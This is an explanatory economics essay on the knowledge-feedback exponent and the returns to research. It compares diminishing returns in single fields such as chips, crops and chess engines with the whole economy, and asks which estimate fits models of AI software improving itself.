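# Diminishing returns to research in a single field and in the whole economy, and which applies to AI software

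## What the knowledge-feedback exponent measures

Economists use the knowledge-feedback exponent, written φ (phi), to describe how a field's existing knowledge affects the pace of further research. It comes from models of economic growth in which technology improves because people look for ideas. When φ is positive, researchers get more done as knowledge accumulates, and when it is negative, they get less done because the easy discoveries have already been made. Forecasters have since used these models to work out whether AI progress would speed up or slow down once AI systems do AI research.

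Researchers in a narrow field can run short of ideas while people elsewhere in the economy keep finding them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) illustrate this possibility with a sequence of technologies: steam power, electric power, the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and gene editing. Each may offer limited room for improvement, with growth continuing because people keep opening new areas. Research productivity would then fall year by year within any one area, but might not decline across the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues found declines at both levels, though of very different severity. Comparing the two requires a measure of how fast research gets harder, and the standard measure comes from a model with only one field.

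### The idea production function

Growth models of the early 1990s, above all Paul Romer's of 1990, made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers. Double the researchers and growth would double, permanently. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. Research effort had risen enormously and growth rates had not. Jones modified Romer's model so that research could get harder as technology advances. The result is an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research input and existing knowledge:

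growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy it is usually total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. For a single field it could be the number of transistors on a chip or crop yield. Because the left side is a growth rate, the model defines one idea as whatever raises A by a fixed per cent. Bloom and colleagues admit that this is a convention, and that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For some measures of progress, it is unclear whether A should be the measure itself, its logarithm or its exponential. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) suggests choosing the version that would eventually grow exponentially if research input grew exponentially.

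R is research input, the effective quantity of research effort. Economists measure it as the number of researchers, or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage. The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale.

The parallelization exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the flow of new ideas when research input at one moment rises by 1%. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. According to Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, we should expect λ to be below 1 because some of the extra researchers will find the same things. The model also treats λ as the same at every scale, which is a strong assumption. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this assumption becomes implausible for the huge numbers of "researchers" that automation could supply, since extra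 researchers help only as far as there are separate useful tasks for them to do at the same time.

The remaining parameter, β (beta), measures diminishing returns. When λ is 1, research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by R, which equals θ · A^(−β). So β is the percentage by which research productivity falls when the level of technology rises by 1%. If λ is 1 and β is zero, the equation becomes Romer's model, in which research never gets harder.

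### Two forces in one exponent

Multiplying both sides of the equation by A turns the growth rate into the absolute amount of technology that researchers add each year:

yearly addition to A = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The power on A is now 1 − β, which is φ. Jones has used both forms of the equation in different papers, and they are equivalent. However, β concerns percentage gains while φ concerns absolute gains, and these gains can move in opposite directions. The table shows how the gains from a fixed group of researchers change when technology doubles.

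| β | φ | Absolute progress per year | Percentage growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | rises by 41% | falls by 29% |
| 1 | 0 | unchanged | halves |
| 2 | −1 | halves | falls by three quarters |

The row for β = 0.5 is the confusing one. Each researcher adds more knowledge as knowledge accumulates, but a constant number of researchers cannot sustain a constant growth rate, because the absolute step needed for each further per cent grows faster than their output. When Bloom and colleagues write that ideas are getting harder to find, they mean that β is above zero, which is compatible with a positive φ.

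Jones defines φ as the net effect of two opposing forces. The first is that earlier knowledge helps later research. For example, a chemist with a good theory of bonding wastes fewer experiments. Jones's 2004 chapter uses the familiar name for this, standing on shoulders. The second is fishing out, in which researchers use up the easy ideas and later ideas take more research to find. The name comes from a pond stocked with a hundred fish, where each catch leaves fewer to find.

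An estimate of φ therefore cannot show how strong either force is. φ could be zero in a field where old results neither help nor hinder new research, or in a field that is using up its ideas very quickly while its instruments and theory improve just as quickly. The two fields would look identical in the data until one of the forces changed, for example if the supply of better instruments stopped.

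### From the equation to steady growth

Suppose research input grows at a constant rate. Technology then tends towards a balanced growth path, a state in which every quantity in the model grows at a constant rate. The rate follows in a few lines. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the right side of the idea production function must stay constant too. Growth in R pushes R^λ up at λ times the growth rate of R. Growth in A pulls A^(−β) down at β times the growth rate of A. The two must cancel:

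λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

and so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. In the long run, a field's technology grows r times as fast as its research input.

If research input in a hypothetical field grows 4% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 2, then r is 0.5 and technology grows 2% a year. Research input doubles roughly every 17 years and technology every 35.

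If the field's funders freeze research input at its current level, growth continues but slows, from 2% to 1% after 25 years and to 0.5% after 75. If they instead double the research staff overnight and then go back to adding 4% a year, growth jumps to 4%. Because technology is then advancing faster, research also gets harder faster, which brings growth back towards 2%. The field ends up with technology about 41% better than it would otherwise have had, and the same growth rate as at the start. As long as staff grows 4% a year, growth that falls below 2% also rises back towards it, so the path is stable for any β above zero.

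The pull is weaker when β is lower, and it can be very weak. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates how long an economy growing at 2% would take to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1%. It would take 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2. A field with a low β may therefore be away from its balanced growth path for its entire recorded history.

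This matters for estimating r because the easiest method is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. They accept it for rough calculations but warn that its results can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more.

Even a perfect estimate of r does not determine φ. The invented field had λ = 1 and β = 2, so φ = −1. A field with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 would also turn 4% growth in research into 2% growth in technology, but its φ is 0. Absolute progress gets harder for each generation of researchers in the first field but not in the second. Steady growth rates alone cannot distinguish the two fields, so calculating φ from them always requires assuming a value for λ, very often 1.

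### Why r = 1 matters for AI

In the hypothetical field, the number of researchers kept growing because of hiring set outside the model. The value of r determined how fast growth was, and any positive value gave steady growth. This changes when the technology does its own research.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes an equation in the style of Jones as the canonical choice in models of AI progress. A simple version appears in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It holds computing hardware fixed and assumes that AI has taken over AI research, so that the amount of research labour is proportional to the level of software. Write S for that level, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can perform. Software that is twice as efficient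 lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R is then a constant times S, and substituting this into the idea production function, with S in place of A, gives

growth rate of S = constant · S^λ · S^(−β) = constant · S^(λ−β)

Better software now supplies more researchers, which speeds up its growth with strength λ, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which slows its growth with strength β. If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r > 1, the growth rate rises as software improves.

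Suppose the first doubling of software takes a year, and let λ be 1. With β = 2, so that r is 0.5, the second doubling takes two years, the third four and the fourth eight. With β = 1, every doubling takes a year. With β = 0.5, so that r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than three and a half years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, which means the growth rate rises so fast that the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means that r for AI software may well exceed 1.

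*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses the same algebra but defines r as 1 + λ − β, the power on technology when the left side of the equation is the absolute rate of change. Both versions of r equal 1 at the border between slowing and accelerating progress, but they differ elsewhere. In the last example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The usual belief is that the curve fits for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, until progress meets some limit. Jones considers one such limit. If there is a best possible idea, technology in the model reaches it in finite time and then stops improving. A more serious difficulty is that the finite date depends on the choice of a power law. In an example Ord gives, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of technology, and progress becomes faster than any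 exponential but never reaches infinity. A real process could also reach infinity at a finite date only if the time from one AI system to its successor shrank towards zero. An r above 1 is therefore better evidence that progress would accelerate than that the acceleration would take any particular shape.

The threshold of 1 also assumes that hardware is fixed and that there is no other feedback. If hardware keeps growing, software can keep improving even with r below 1. With r at 0.5, software would settle into growing at the same rate as the hardware. The threshold is also lower if better technology raises output and part of that output pays for more research. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, growth becomes hyperbolic once r plus the exponent on capital in the production of goods exceeds 1. With that exponent at one third, an r of just over two thirds would be enough. *When Does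 Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between research fields as well.

All of this takes r as known. But estimating r requires choosing which research effort to count and which technology to measure, and the model doesn't specify either. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with computer chess. The research input could be the people who work on the leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. While a field is young, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from almost nothing. If the efficiency of chess engines rose 30% a year while the narrow count grew 40% and the broad count 15%, dividing the growth rates would give an r of 0.75 with the narrow count and 2 with the broad one, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

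Jones raises the same problem for countries, noting that nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only because of ideas from its own researchers. Widening the boundary to include more technology as well as more researchers changes r again. Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the American economy. With λ = 1, that makes r equal to 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy that contains them. AI software has its own subfields and is part of computing, which is part of that economy. Someone could calculate r for each of these, and the values would differ, so we have to decide which one belongs in the equation for software that improves itself.

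## Deciding what counts as one field

Anyone estimating returns to research in a field defines the field by choosing which progress to measure and which researchers to count. Ideally, the count includes everyone whose work affects that progress and nobody else, though researchers can rarely be separated so neatly.

### Narrow and broad counts

In a hypothetical version of the computer chess example from Erdil and colleagues, the engines become 40% more efficient each year. Twenty people work on the leading engines, a number that grows 60% a year, and 2,000 people work on game-playing programs of all kinds, a number that grows 20% a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of people gives an r of 0.67 if the field is the leading engines and 2 if it is all game-playing programs.

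These rates cannot last, because the 20 are part of the 2,000, and at these rates the narrow group would be as large as the broad one after 16 years. Growth in the narrow count has to fall towards 20% before then, and the engines' efficiency growth afterwards would show which count was better. If progress depends on the narrow group, with r at 0.67, efficiency growth would eventually drop to about 13% a year. If progress depends on the broad group, with r at 2, efficiency growth would stay at 40%.

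In a young field, that later record doesn't exist yet, and the narrow count is still growing fast from a tiny base. The two counts therefore differ most early on, when there is the least data for choosing between them.

Older fields have the problem too. Bloom and colleagues tried several counts of research against the same measure of progress:

| Measure of progress | Research counted | Rise in research input | Research productivity |
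|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | Semiconductor research at all the main firms | 8-fold | fell 8-fold |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | All research at chip firms, plus part of that at conglomerates | 26-fold | fell 26-fold |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | Semiconductor research at Intel only | 347-fold | fell 347-fold |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | Seeds only | 10.6-fold | fell 3.8-fold |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | Seeds and crop protection | 1.7-fold | rose about 1.7-fold |
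| Years of life saved from cancer, 1975–2006 | Publications on clinical trials | 14.1-fold | fell 4.8-fold |
| Years of life saved from cancer, 1975–2006 | All publications | 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |

For chips, narrowing the topic lowers the measured growth in research, while narrowing the list of firms raises it. To get the 8-fold figure, Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors. At Intel that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the weighting removes more of the later spending. The 347-fold figure applies the same weighting to Intel alone. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth mostly reflects one company's rise. Chip density grew about 35% a year throughout. With λ = 1, r is therefore 7.3 using the 8-fold figure and 2.6 using the 347-fold figure.

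Cotton research became less productive over those forty years if only seed research is counted, but more productive if crop protection (research on herbicides and pesticides) is included. This is because spending on crop protection grew much more slowly than spending on seeds. The broader count is probably the better match, since progress is measured by the cotton that farmers harvest, which depends on pests as well as seeds.

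Sometimes no count is adequate. The economist William Nordhaus compiled a long series on the price of light, which is an unusually good measure of progress. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, a 60-hour week of work in 1900 could buy ten days of bright, continuous light from carbon-filament bulbs. By 1920 it could buy more than five months, thanks to tungsten filaments, and by 1990 ten years. Soon afterwards, compact fluorescent bulbs raised that to 52 years.

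Bloom and colleagues wanted to use this series but gave up because they could not decide which research to count. Light became cheaper through better electric generators as well as fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Counting only the people who worked on lamps would leave out the generator engineers, but counting all of those engineers would include a great deal of work done for factories and railways. Bloom and colleagues dropped other cases for the same reason and published the ones they were most confident in. Their sample therefore probably favours self-contained fields over technologies that draw on many kinds of research.

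### When growth comes from new product lines

Even a perfect count of a narrow field leaves out fields that do not exist yet. Someone who tracked every steam engineer of the nineteenth century would have seen diminishing returns to steam research but learned nothing about the electric motor. If growth comes mainly from new product lines, as in the sequence from steam power to gene editing, narrow studies will miss most of it.

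Bloom and colleagues answer this with an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product line and all growth comes from inventing new ones. In this case, A is the number of product lines. If new lines are as easy to find as ever, the model is Romer's original one, and a rising number of researchers should produce rising growth.

The American data show nothing like this. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while productivity growth fell somewhat, so research productivity across the economy dropped by a factor of 41. The measure of effort is rough, because it comes from national accounts that count spending on films and music along with research, and it leaves out research done abroad. But neither problem seems large enough to account for a 41-fold fall.

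Bloom and colleagues leave open one way for research productivity to fall across the whole economy without new product lines becoming harder to find. Suppose an economy has 100 researchers, with 50 looking for new product lines and 50 improving old ones. Later it has 2,300 researchers, but all the added ones work on improving existing products. If the 50 looking for new lines find them as often as before, and growth depends on what they find, research productivity for the whole economy falls 23-fold.

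Bloom and colleagues consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model that would keep the number of such researchers constant while the population grows. Their argument is theoretical, and nobody has split the spending data by purpose to check it. It is more plausible that research on new lines has grown, but more slowly than research as a whole, in which case the aggregate figures exaggerate how much harder new lines have become to find.

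### When researchers spread over more products

Aggregate figures can also mislead in the opposite direction, because research can get harder for the economy as a whole without getting harder for any single product. Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, Pietro Peretto, and Alwyn Young built models with this feature in 1998, and Peter Howitt built another in 1999. They were responding to the evidence Jones had raised against Romer's model.

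In these models an economy with S researchers makes N products. In the simplest case the researchers divide evenly, and each product improves at a rate that depends only on how many people work on it:

growth rate of each product's quality = α · S/N

The constant α (alpha) is research productivity within one product. It never falls, so β for a single product is zero.

Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products, and each product improves 2% a year. A few decades later the population has grown, and 1,000 researchers work on 100 products. Each product still has ten researchers and still improves 2% a year. An economist who saw only the totals would find ten times as many researchers producing the same growth, and conclude that research had become ten times harder. The models require the number of products to keep pace with the population, and Peretto cites many studies that find it does, both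 over time and across countries.

This is why Bloom and colleagues studied individual products. If the models were right, research productivity would have been steady for chips and for each crop, but mostly it was not. For instance, research on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while growth in corn yields fell by more than half.

A defender of the models can reply that "chips" is still too broad, because each firm may make its own variety of chip and the number of firms has grown. So Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity within individual firms. They used listed American companies that report research spending, and took sales growth as one measure of progress. Research productivity rose at 12% of the 469 companies they could follow for three decades, stayed roughly constant at 4%, and fell at the rest.

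The company data are weaker evidence than the corn data. Young companies often grow quickly from a small base and then slow down, which would look like falling research productivity even if their research had not become harder. Companies can also add products, and Intel's research went from mostly semiconductors in 1970 to mostly other things by 2010, so the spread of research across products that these models describe could have happened within Intel. Still, defending the claim that research productivity is constant means dividing products more finely each time a new study appears, which seems hard to do for corn.

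### AI software as a bundle of subfields

AI software is a collection of technologies that improve separately. Some researchers work on a language model's architecture, which is the layout of its neural network, or on its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network during training. Others choose and clean the training data. Post-training turns a network that predicts text into a usable assistant, and inference methods determine how the finished model uses computing power when it answers.

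Even specialists draw the boundary in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data as a driver of progress separate from algorithms. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) treats data, architectures and learning algorithms as three components of AI research, and describes an AI system that made discoveries in all three. The system designed 105 architectures that outperformed DeltaNet, a human-designed one, and its methods for cleaning training data raised average test scores by about four points. One could in principle estimate a separate r for each component.

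Anyone making such estimates could easily repeat the steam engineer's mistake. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, changed one component at a time and measured how much computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements they tested cut the computing power needed by less than half. Two larger changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, which processes a whole passage at once. The other was a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data.

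Someone who defined the field as LSTM research in 2016 would have measured the returns to refining a design that was about to become obsolete. Defining it as language-model training would have included the design that replaced LSTMs. Returns in this broader field could still diminish, for the reason Bloom and colleagues give about the economy. New architectures may keep arriving but take more and more research to find. Two large changes in architecture are far too few to tell whether this is happening.

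Progress in separate subfields is also hard to combine. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the components they had tested, they got a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM. Making the same changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement, because their effects partly overlapped. Measuring progress in each subfield and multiplying the results would therefore overstate the whole field's growth rate, and thus r, by about half.

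The product-variety models raise another problem, which is which researchers to count. One estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of OpenAI's staff at about 2.3-fold a year. But AI companies have also taken on more kinds of work, such as video generation and coding agents. If the number of research lines grew 1.5-fold a year, staff per line would grow only about 1.5-fold. Comparing progress in language models with growth in total staff would then give an r roughly half as large as comparing it with growth in language-model staff. Past totals would also be a poor guide to the effects of automation if AI researchers joined existing lines instead of opening new ones, because research per line would then grow much faster than it has so far.

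OpenAI's staff is a narrow count of researchers in a young field. Ten years of growth at 2.3-fold a year would multiply it about 4,000-fold. Like the count for Intel, it leaves out researchers at rivals whose ideas the company uses, including those at Google who introduced the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) broadens the input beyond staff by averaging the growth of human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI models that help with research, with each weighted by what companies spend on it.

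For software that does its own research, the relevant measure of progress is how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that inference efficiency corresponds most directly to this number, whereas existing estimates of r use training efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates of threefold progress a year for pretraining, the main stage of training, and 3.5-fold for all stages together. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about threefold a year, close to the pretraining figure.

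Inference should be grouped with training, because one way to reduce the compute needed for each answer is to train a small model until it matches a larger one, and the people who do this work on training. A field that includes both, along with the researchers who work on each, fits the self-improvement model better than either alone.

### Signs of a badly drawn boundary

A good first check is to find out who produced the largest jumps in the data. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, became much more efficient in 2020 when its developers adopted a small neural network called NNUE to judge positions. The method came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to the history in *Stockfish NNUE*, Yu Nasu introduced it for shogi programs in 2018, and a programmer known as Nodchip adapted it for Stockfish the following year. YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), a guide by the developer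 of a shogi engine, adds that shogi programmers had borrowed from Stockfish for about five years and given almost nothing back. That developer had predicted a gain of around 100 rating points, which would let the engine play equally well with half the computing time, by the conversion that Erdil and colleagues use.

Counting only chess-engine developers leaves out Nasu and attributes to those developers a burst of productivity that was partly someone else's work. Widening the count to everyone who writes game-playing programs would include Nasu, but would still leave out the people outside game-playing who developed neural networks. One large improvement from outside the field doesn't necessarily ruin an estimate, but if most of the large improvements come from outside, the field is defined too narrowly.

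A count of researchers can also be too broad, including many people who were working on something else. Erdil and colleagues measured how much less experience programs needed to reach a given skill in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. As the research input, they counted everyone who had published on reinforcement learning, though many of these people presumably had other goals. They had too little data to compare alternative counts, and they warn that their results for such fields depend on the count they chose.

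Another bad sign is when a field's measured progress appears or vanishes depending on which algorithm is the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing power. Suppose nobody invents anything for five years, but companies train larger Transformers every year. Algorithms would seem to improve steadily when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against the first Transformer. The comparison with the LSTM would then count growth in hardware as progress in a field meant to include only software, which matters a great deal for a model that keeps hardware fixed.

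Erdil and colleagues also test the input measure statistically. They fit the idea production function twice, once normally and once with λ set to zero, so that research input has no effect on progress. If the normal version fits no better, there is little reason to trust the input measure. For Stockfish, with test runs per day as the input, the normal version fits clearly better (p = 0.004). For American productivity, with the research series from Bloom and colleagues, it does not (p = 0.13).

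Neither result settles where a field's boundary should go. American research and productivity both rose so smoothly that even the right count of research might fail the test. Stockfish could pass only because volunteers ran more tests of the engine whenever it was already improving quickly.

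## Comparing measured exponents for single fields and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues calculated β for the American economy, computer chips, four crops and several hundred companies. Their results run from −0.9 for cotton to 7.2 for corn, with the whole economy at 3.4. This spread comes partly from real differences in how quickly research gets harder and partly from measuring progress in different units.

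### How Bloom and colleagues calculated β

With λ set to 1, they could calculate β from two growth rates:

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of A

In the whole economy, research productivity fell 5.3% a year while total factor productivity grew about 1.6% a year, which makes β 3.4.

β can be calculated by dividing either the rate at which research productivity falls or the growth rate of research input by the growth rate of technology. The two methods give the same β if technology grows at a constant rate, because research productivity then falls exactly as fast as research input rises. They give different values if growth speeds up or slows down. Research on corn seed grew 7.8% a year while yield growth more than halved, so research productivity fell 9.9% a year. β for corn is therefore 7.2 using the fall in research productivity, but 5.7 using the growth in research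 input. For cotton seed, where yield growth sped up, the figures are 2.5 and 4.3.

Bloom and colleagues measured progress differently in each case. For the economy they averaged productivity growth over each decade since the 1930s. For chips they assumed that transistor density grew a steady 35% a year, the rate implied by Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For crops they took national yields per acre, smoothed out the effects of weather and calculated growth over five-year periods. For companies they averaged growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker over a decade, and left out decades in which a company shrank. They gave no β for medical research, where they measured progress by new drugs or years of life saved, neither of which grows exponentially.

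They measured research input by dividing all research spending, including money for equipment and materials, by the average income of men with a university degree. Dividing by a price index instead would make research productivity appear to fall as real wages rise. Suppose a field always employs 100 researchers, who improve its technology 2% a year, and their real wages also rise 2% a year. After 35 years the field spends twice as much in real terms for the same growth, so research productivity per inflation-adjusted dollar has halved, although each researcher achieves as much as before.

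As more people went to university, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the income series understates how fast pay rose for equally able graduates, and the estimates overstate both the growth in research and the fall in its productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* by adding one percentage point to yearly wage growth. The results are in the last column of the table.

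| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | β with faster wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Soybean yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 5.5 |
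| Soybean yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Wheat yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Company sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
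| Company stock-market value | three decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Company employment | three decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Company sales per worker | three decades | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The main β column comes from the 2017 working paper. Bloom and colleagues put the economy's β at 3.1 in the version published in 2020, and that is the figure comparable to the 2.5 in the last column.

Adding a percentage point to wage growth lowers β most where technology grows slowly, because β has the growth rate of technology in its denominator. It lowers β by about 1.1 for wheat, whose yields grew 0.9% a year, but by only 0.03 for chips. Any other error in the growth of research input would also change β more where technology grows slowly, so the low β for chips is much more reliable than the high ones for crops.

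Each crop has two values because Bloom and colleagues first counted only research on seeds (cross-breeding and genetic modification), then added research on crop protection. The broader count grew more slowly for every crop, so it gives a lower β. It matches yields better, but its data are worse. Nobody had recorded how companies divided their crop-protection research among crops, so Bloom and colleagues estimated the shares by averaging three related series, including sales of crop-protection products.

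The negative value for cotton probably reflects yield growth that happened to speed up during these four decades, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with research spending. The value cannot be permanent, because with β at −0.9, even a fixed number of researchers would raise yields faster and faster, and yields in the model would become infinite in under 80 years.

All the values assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that wages already adjust for less talented recruits, and that duplicated work should matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles in a year. They also tried a λ of 0.75. Research productivity in the economy then falls 4.1% a year, which makes β about 2.6 and moves φ from −2.4 to −1.6. The returns to research, r, stay at about 0.29, so the choice of λ matters less for r than for φ.

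A narrow field can have a higher or lower β than the economy. Corn, soybeans and wheat have a higher β, as might be expected, since the economy can move on to new fields and a narrow field cannot. But the β for chips is far below the economy's, and the β for cotton is below it on either count of research. The economy's β is therefore a poor stand-in for the β of a field that nobody has measured.

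### Why research productivity fell so fast in semiconductors

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, yet β for chips is 17 times smaller, because β measures the loss in research productivity for each per cent of progress and chips made far more progress. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell 18-fold on the main count of research. The economy's productivity only about tripled between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. With a β of 0.2, chip research would have become only about a fifth less productive if density had tripled.

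Chip companies sustained this progress by adding researchers at 6.8% a year, compared with 4.3% for the whole economy. When progress is steady, a rapid fall in research productivity is mainly a sign that funders are expanding research rapidly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that funders expanded chip research because chips are useful in so many products that the research was worth paying for even as it became more expensive. If chip research had grown only as fast as research in the whole economy, chip density would eventually have grown a little over 20% a year instead of 35%.

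In absolute terms, chip research became far more productive. A researcher in 2014 added about 170,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. Ideas for chips became harder to find only if an idea means a fixed percentage improvement, which is how Bloom and colleagues define it.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, Alston and Pardey (2022) point to this definition in disputing that research productivity is falling. Their evidence comes mainly from American agriculture. The definition determines whether research productivity fell for chips, but not for corn, at least when the count covers seed research only. Even measured in extra bushels per acre, the yearly gain in corn yields per researcher fell about 30-fold between 1969 and 2009. A defender of corn research would do better to question the count of researchers, or to argue that farmers benefited in ways that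 yields do not capture.

### How units change β

Any estimate of β belongs to a particular measure of technology. Suppose someone replaces A with another measure, B, equal to A^k. B grows k times as fast as A, and substituting it into the idea production function gives

growth rate of B = kθ · R^λ · B^(−β/k)

The researchers and their discoveries are the same, but β for B is β for A divided by k. λ is the same for both, so r is k times as large for B.

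Chip density, for example, is the number of transistors per unit of area. An engineer could just as well count transistors along a line, which gives the square root of the density, so k is 0.5. Measured this way, progress is 17.5% a year instead of 35%, β is 0.4 instead of 0.2, and r is 2.5 instead of 5. If k were 0.1, β would be 2 and φ would be −1, compared with a φ of 0.8 for density. Even the sign of φ can depend on the unit, so saying that absolute progress is getting harder means little without a stated unit.

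Comparing chips with the economy involves a much larger change of units. Suppose a 1% rise in chip density raises productivity across the economy by 0.05%, a figure chosen only for illustration. With density growing 35% a year, chips then add 1.75% a year to the economy's productivity. If research input grows 7% a year, β is

- 7 ÷ 35 = 0.2, measured in chip density
- 7 ÷ 1.75 = 4, measured in the contribution to the economy's productivity

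Chips have a higher β than the economy when measured by their contribution, but a far lower one when measured by density. The illustrative weight is also high, because it makes chips responsible for more than all of the economy's productivity growth. With a weight of 0.01, β would be 20.

Density is the right unit for estimating how much research it will take to double chip density again, while chip research's contribution to productivity is the right unit for estimating its effect on national income. The contribution to productivity is unsuitable for judging whether chip research is getting harder, because it also depends on the size of the industry. A small industry has a small weight, and so a large β, however easy its research is.

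It is better to compare the difficulty of research in two fields using the same kind of unit for both. The appendix to Bloom and colleagues' paper allows this with total factor productivity, which statisticians can calculate for an industry or a country. With the faster wage growth, β is 0.3 for the semiconductor industry and 2.5 for the economy. For agriculture it is 1.6 if the research input is American and 2.7 if it is global, though the two estimates cover slightly different years. The β for semiconductors is still far below the economy's, so counting transistors is not the only reason it is low.

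The company estimates also need care because they are based on sales. Sales at the companies in the sample grew about 10% a year, much faster than the economy's productivity. If a product that is 1% better sells 3% more (again, only an illustration), a β of 1.1 in sales becomes 3.3 in product quality. That would be close to the figure for the economy, although the companies' research appears in the table to face much weaker diminishing returns.

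In the model of software that improves itself, the threshold at r = 1 applies only when software is measured by how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Suppose an analyst uses another measure, and each doubling of it lets the same chips run four times as many AI researchers. An r of 0.6 in that measure is an r of 1.2 in the model's unit. Without the conversion, the analyst would predict that progress slows, when in the model, an r of 1.2 means that it accelerates.

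### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole fall in research productivity to the advance of technology. If something else caused part of it, their estimate of β is too high. For example, if stricter regulation accounted for 2 percentage points of the economy's 5.3% yearly fall, the remaining 3.3% would give a β of about 2.1 instead of 3.4. Ideas from other fields make β look lower.

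Why research gets harder also matters when forecasting much faster research. Researchers who make twenty years of progress in two will face twenty years' worth of added difficulty if research gets harder because technology has advanced, but only two years' worth if it gets harder because regulation tightens each year.

Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested the effect of existing knowledge directly, using data on American firms. They found that firms produce more new knowledge when the stock of knowledge is larger, and that the highest research productivity achieved by any firm rose over time. Across firms, research productivity still fell from year to year after the study controlled for knowledge and research labour. Klüppel and Knott concluded that fishing out does not seem to explain the decline.

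This conflicts with Bloom and colleagues less than it appears to, because the two papers use different thresholds. Klüppel and Knott count research as fished out if φ is below zero, whereas Bloom and colleagues require only that β be above zero. Both findings hold if β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips. Klüppel and Knott's results do conflict with β values of 3 or more, if the units are comparable.

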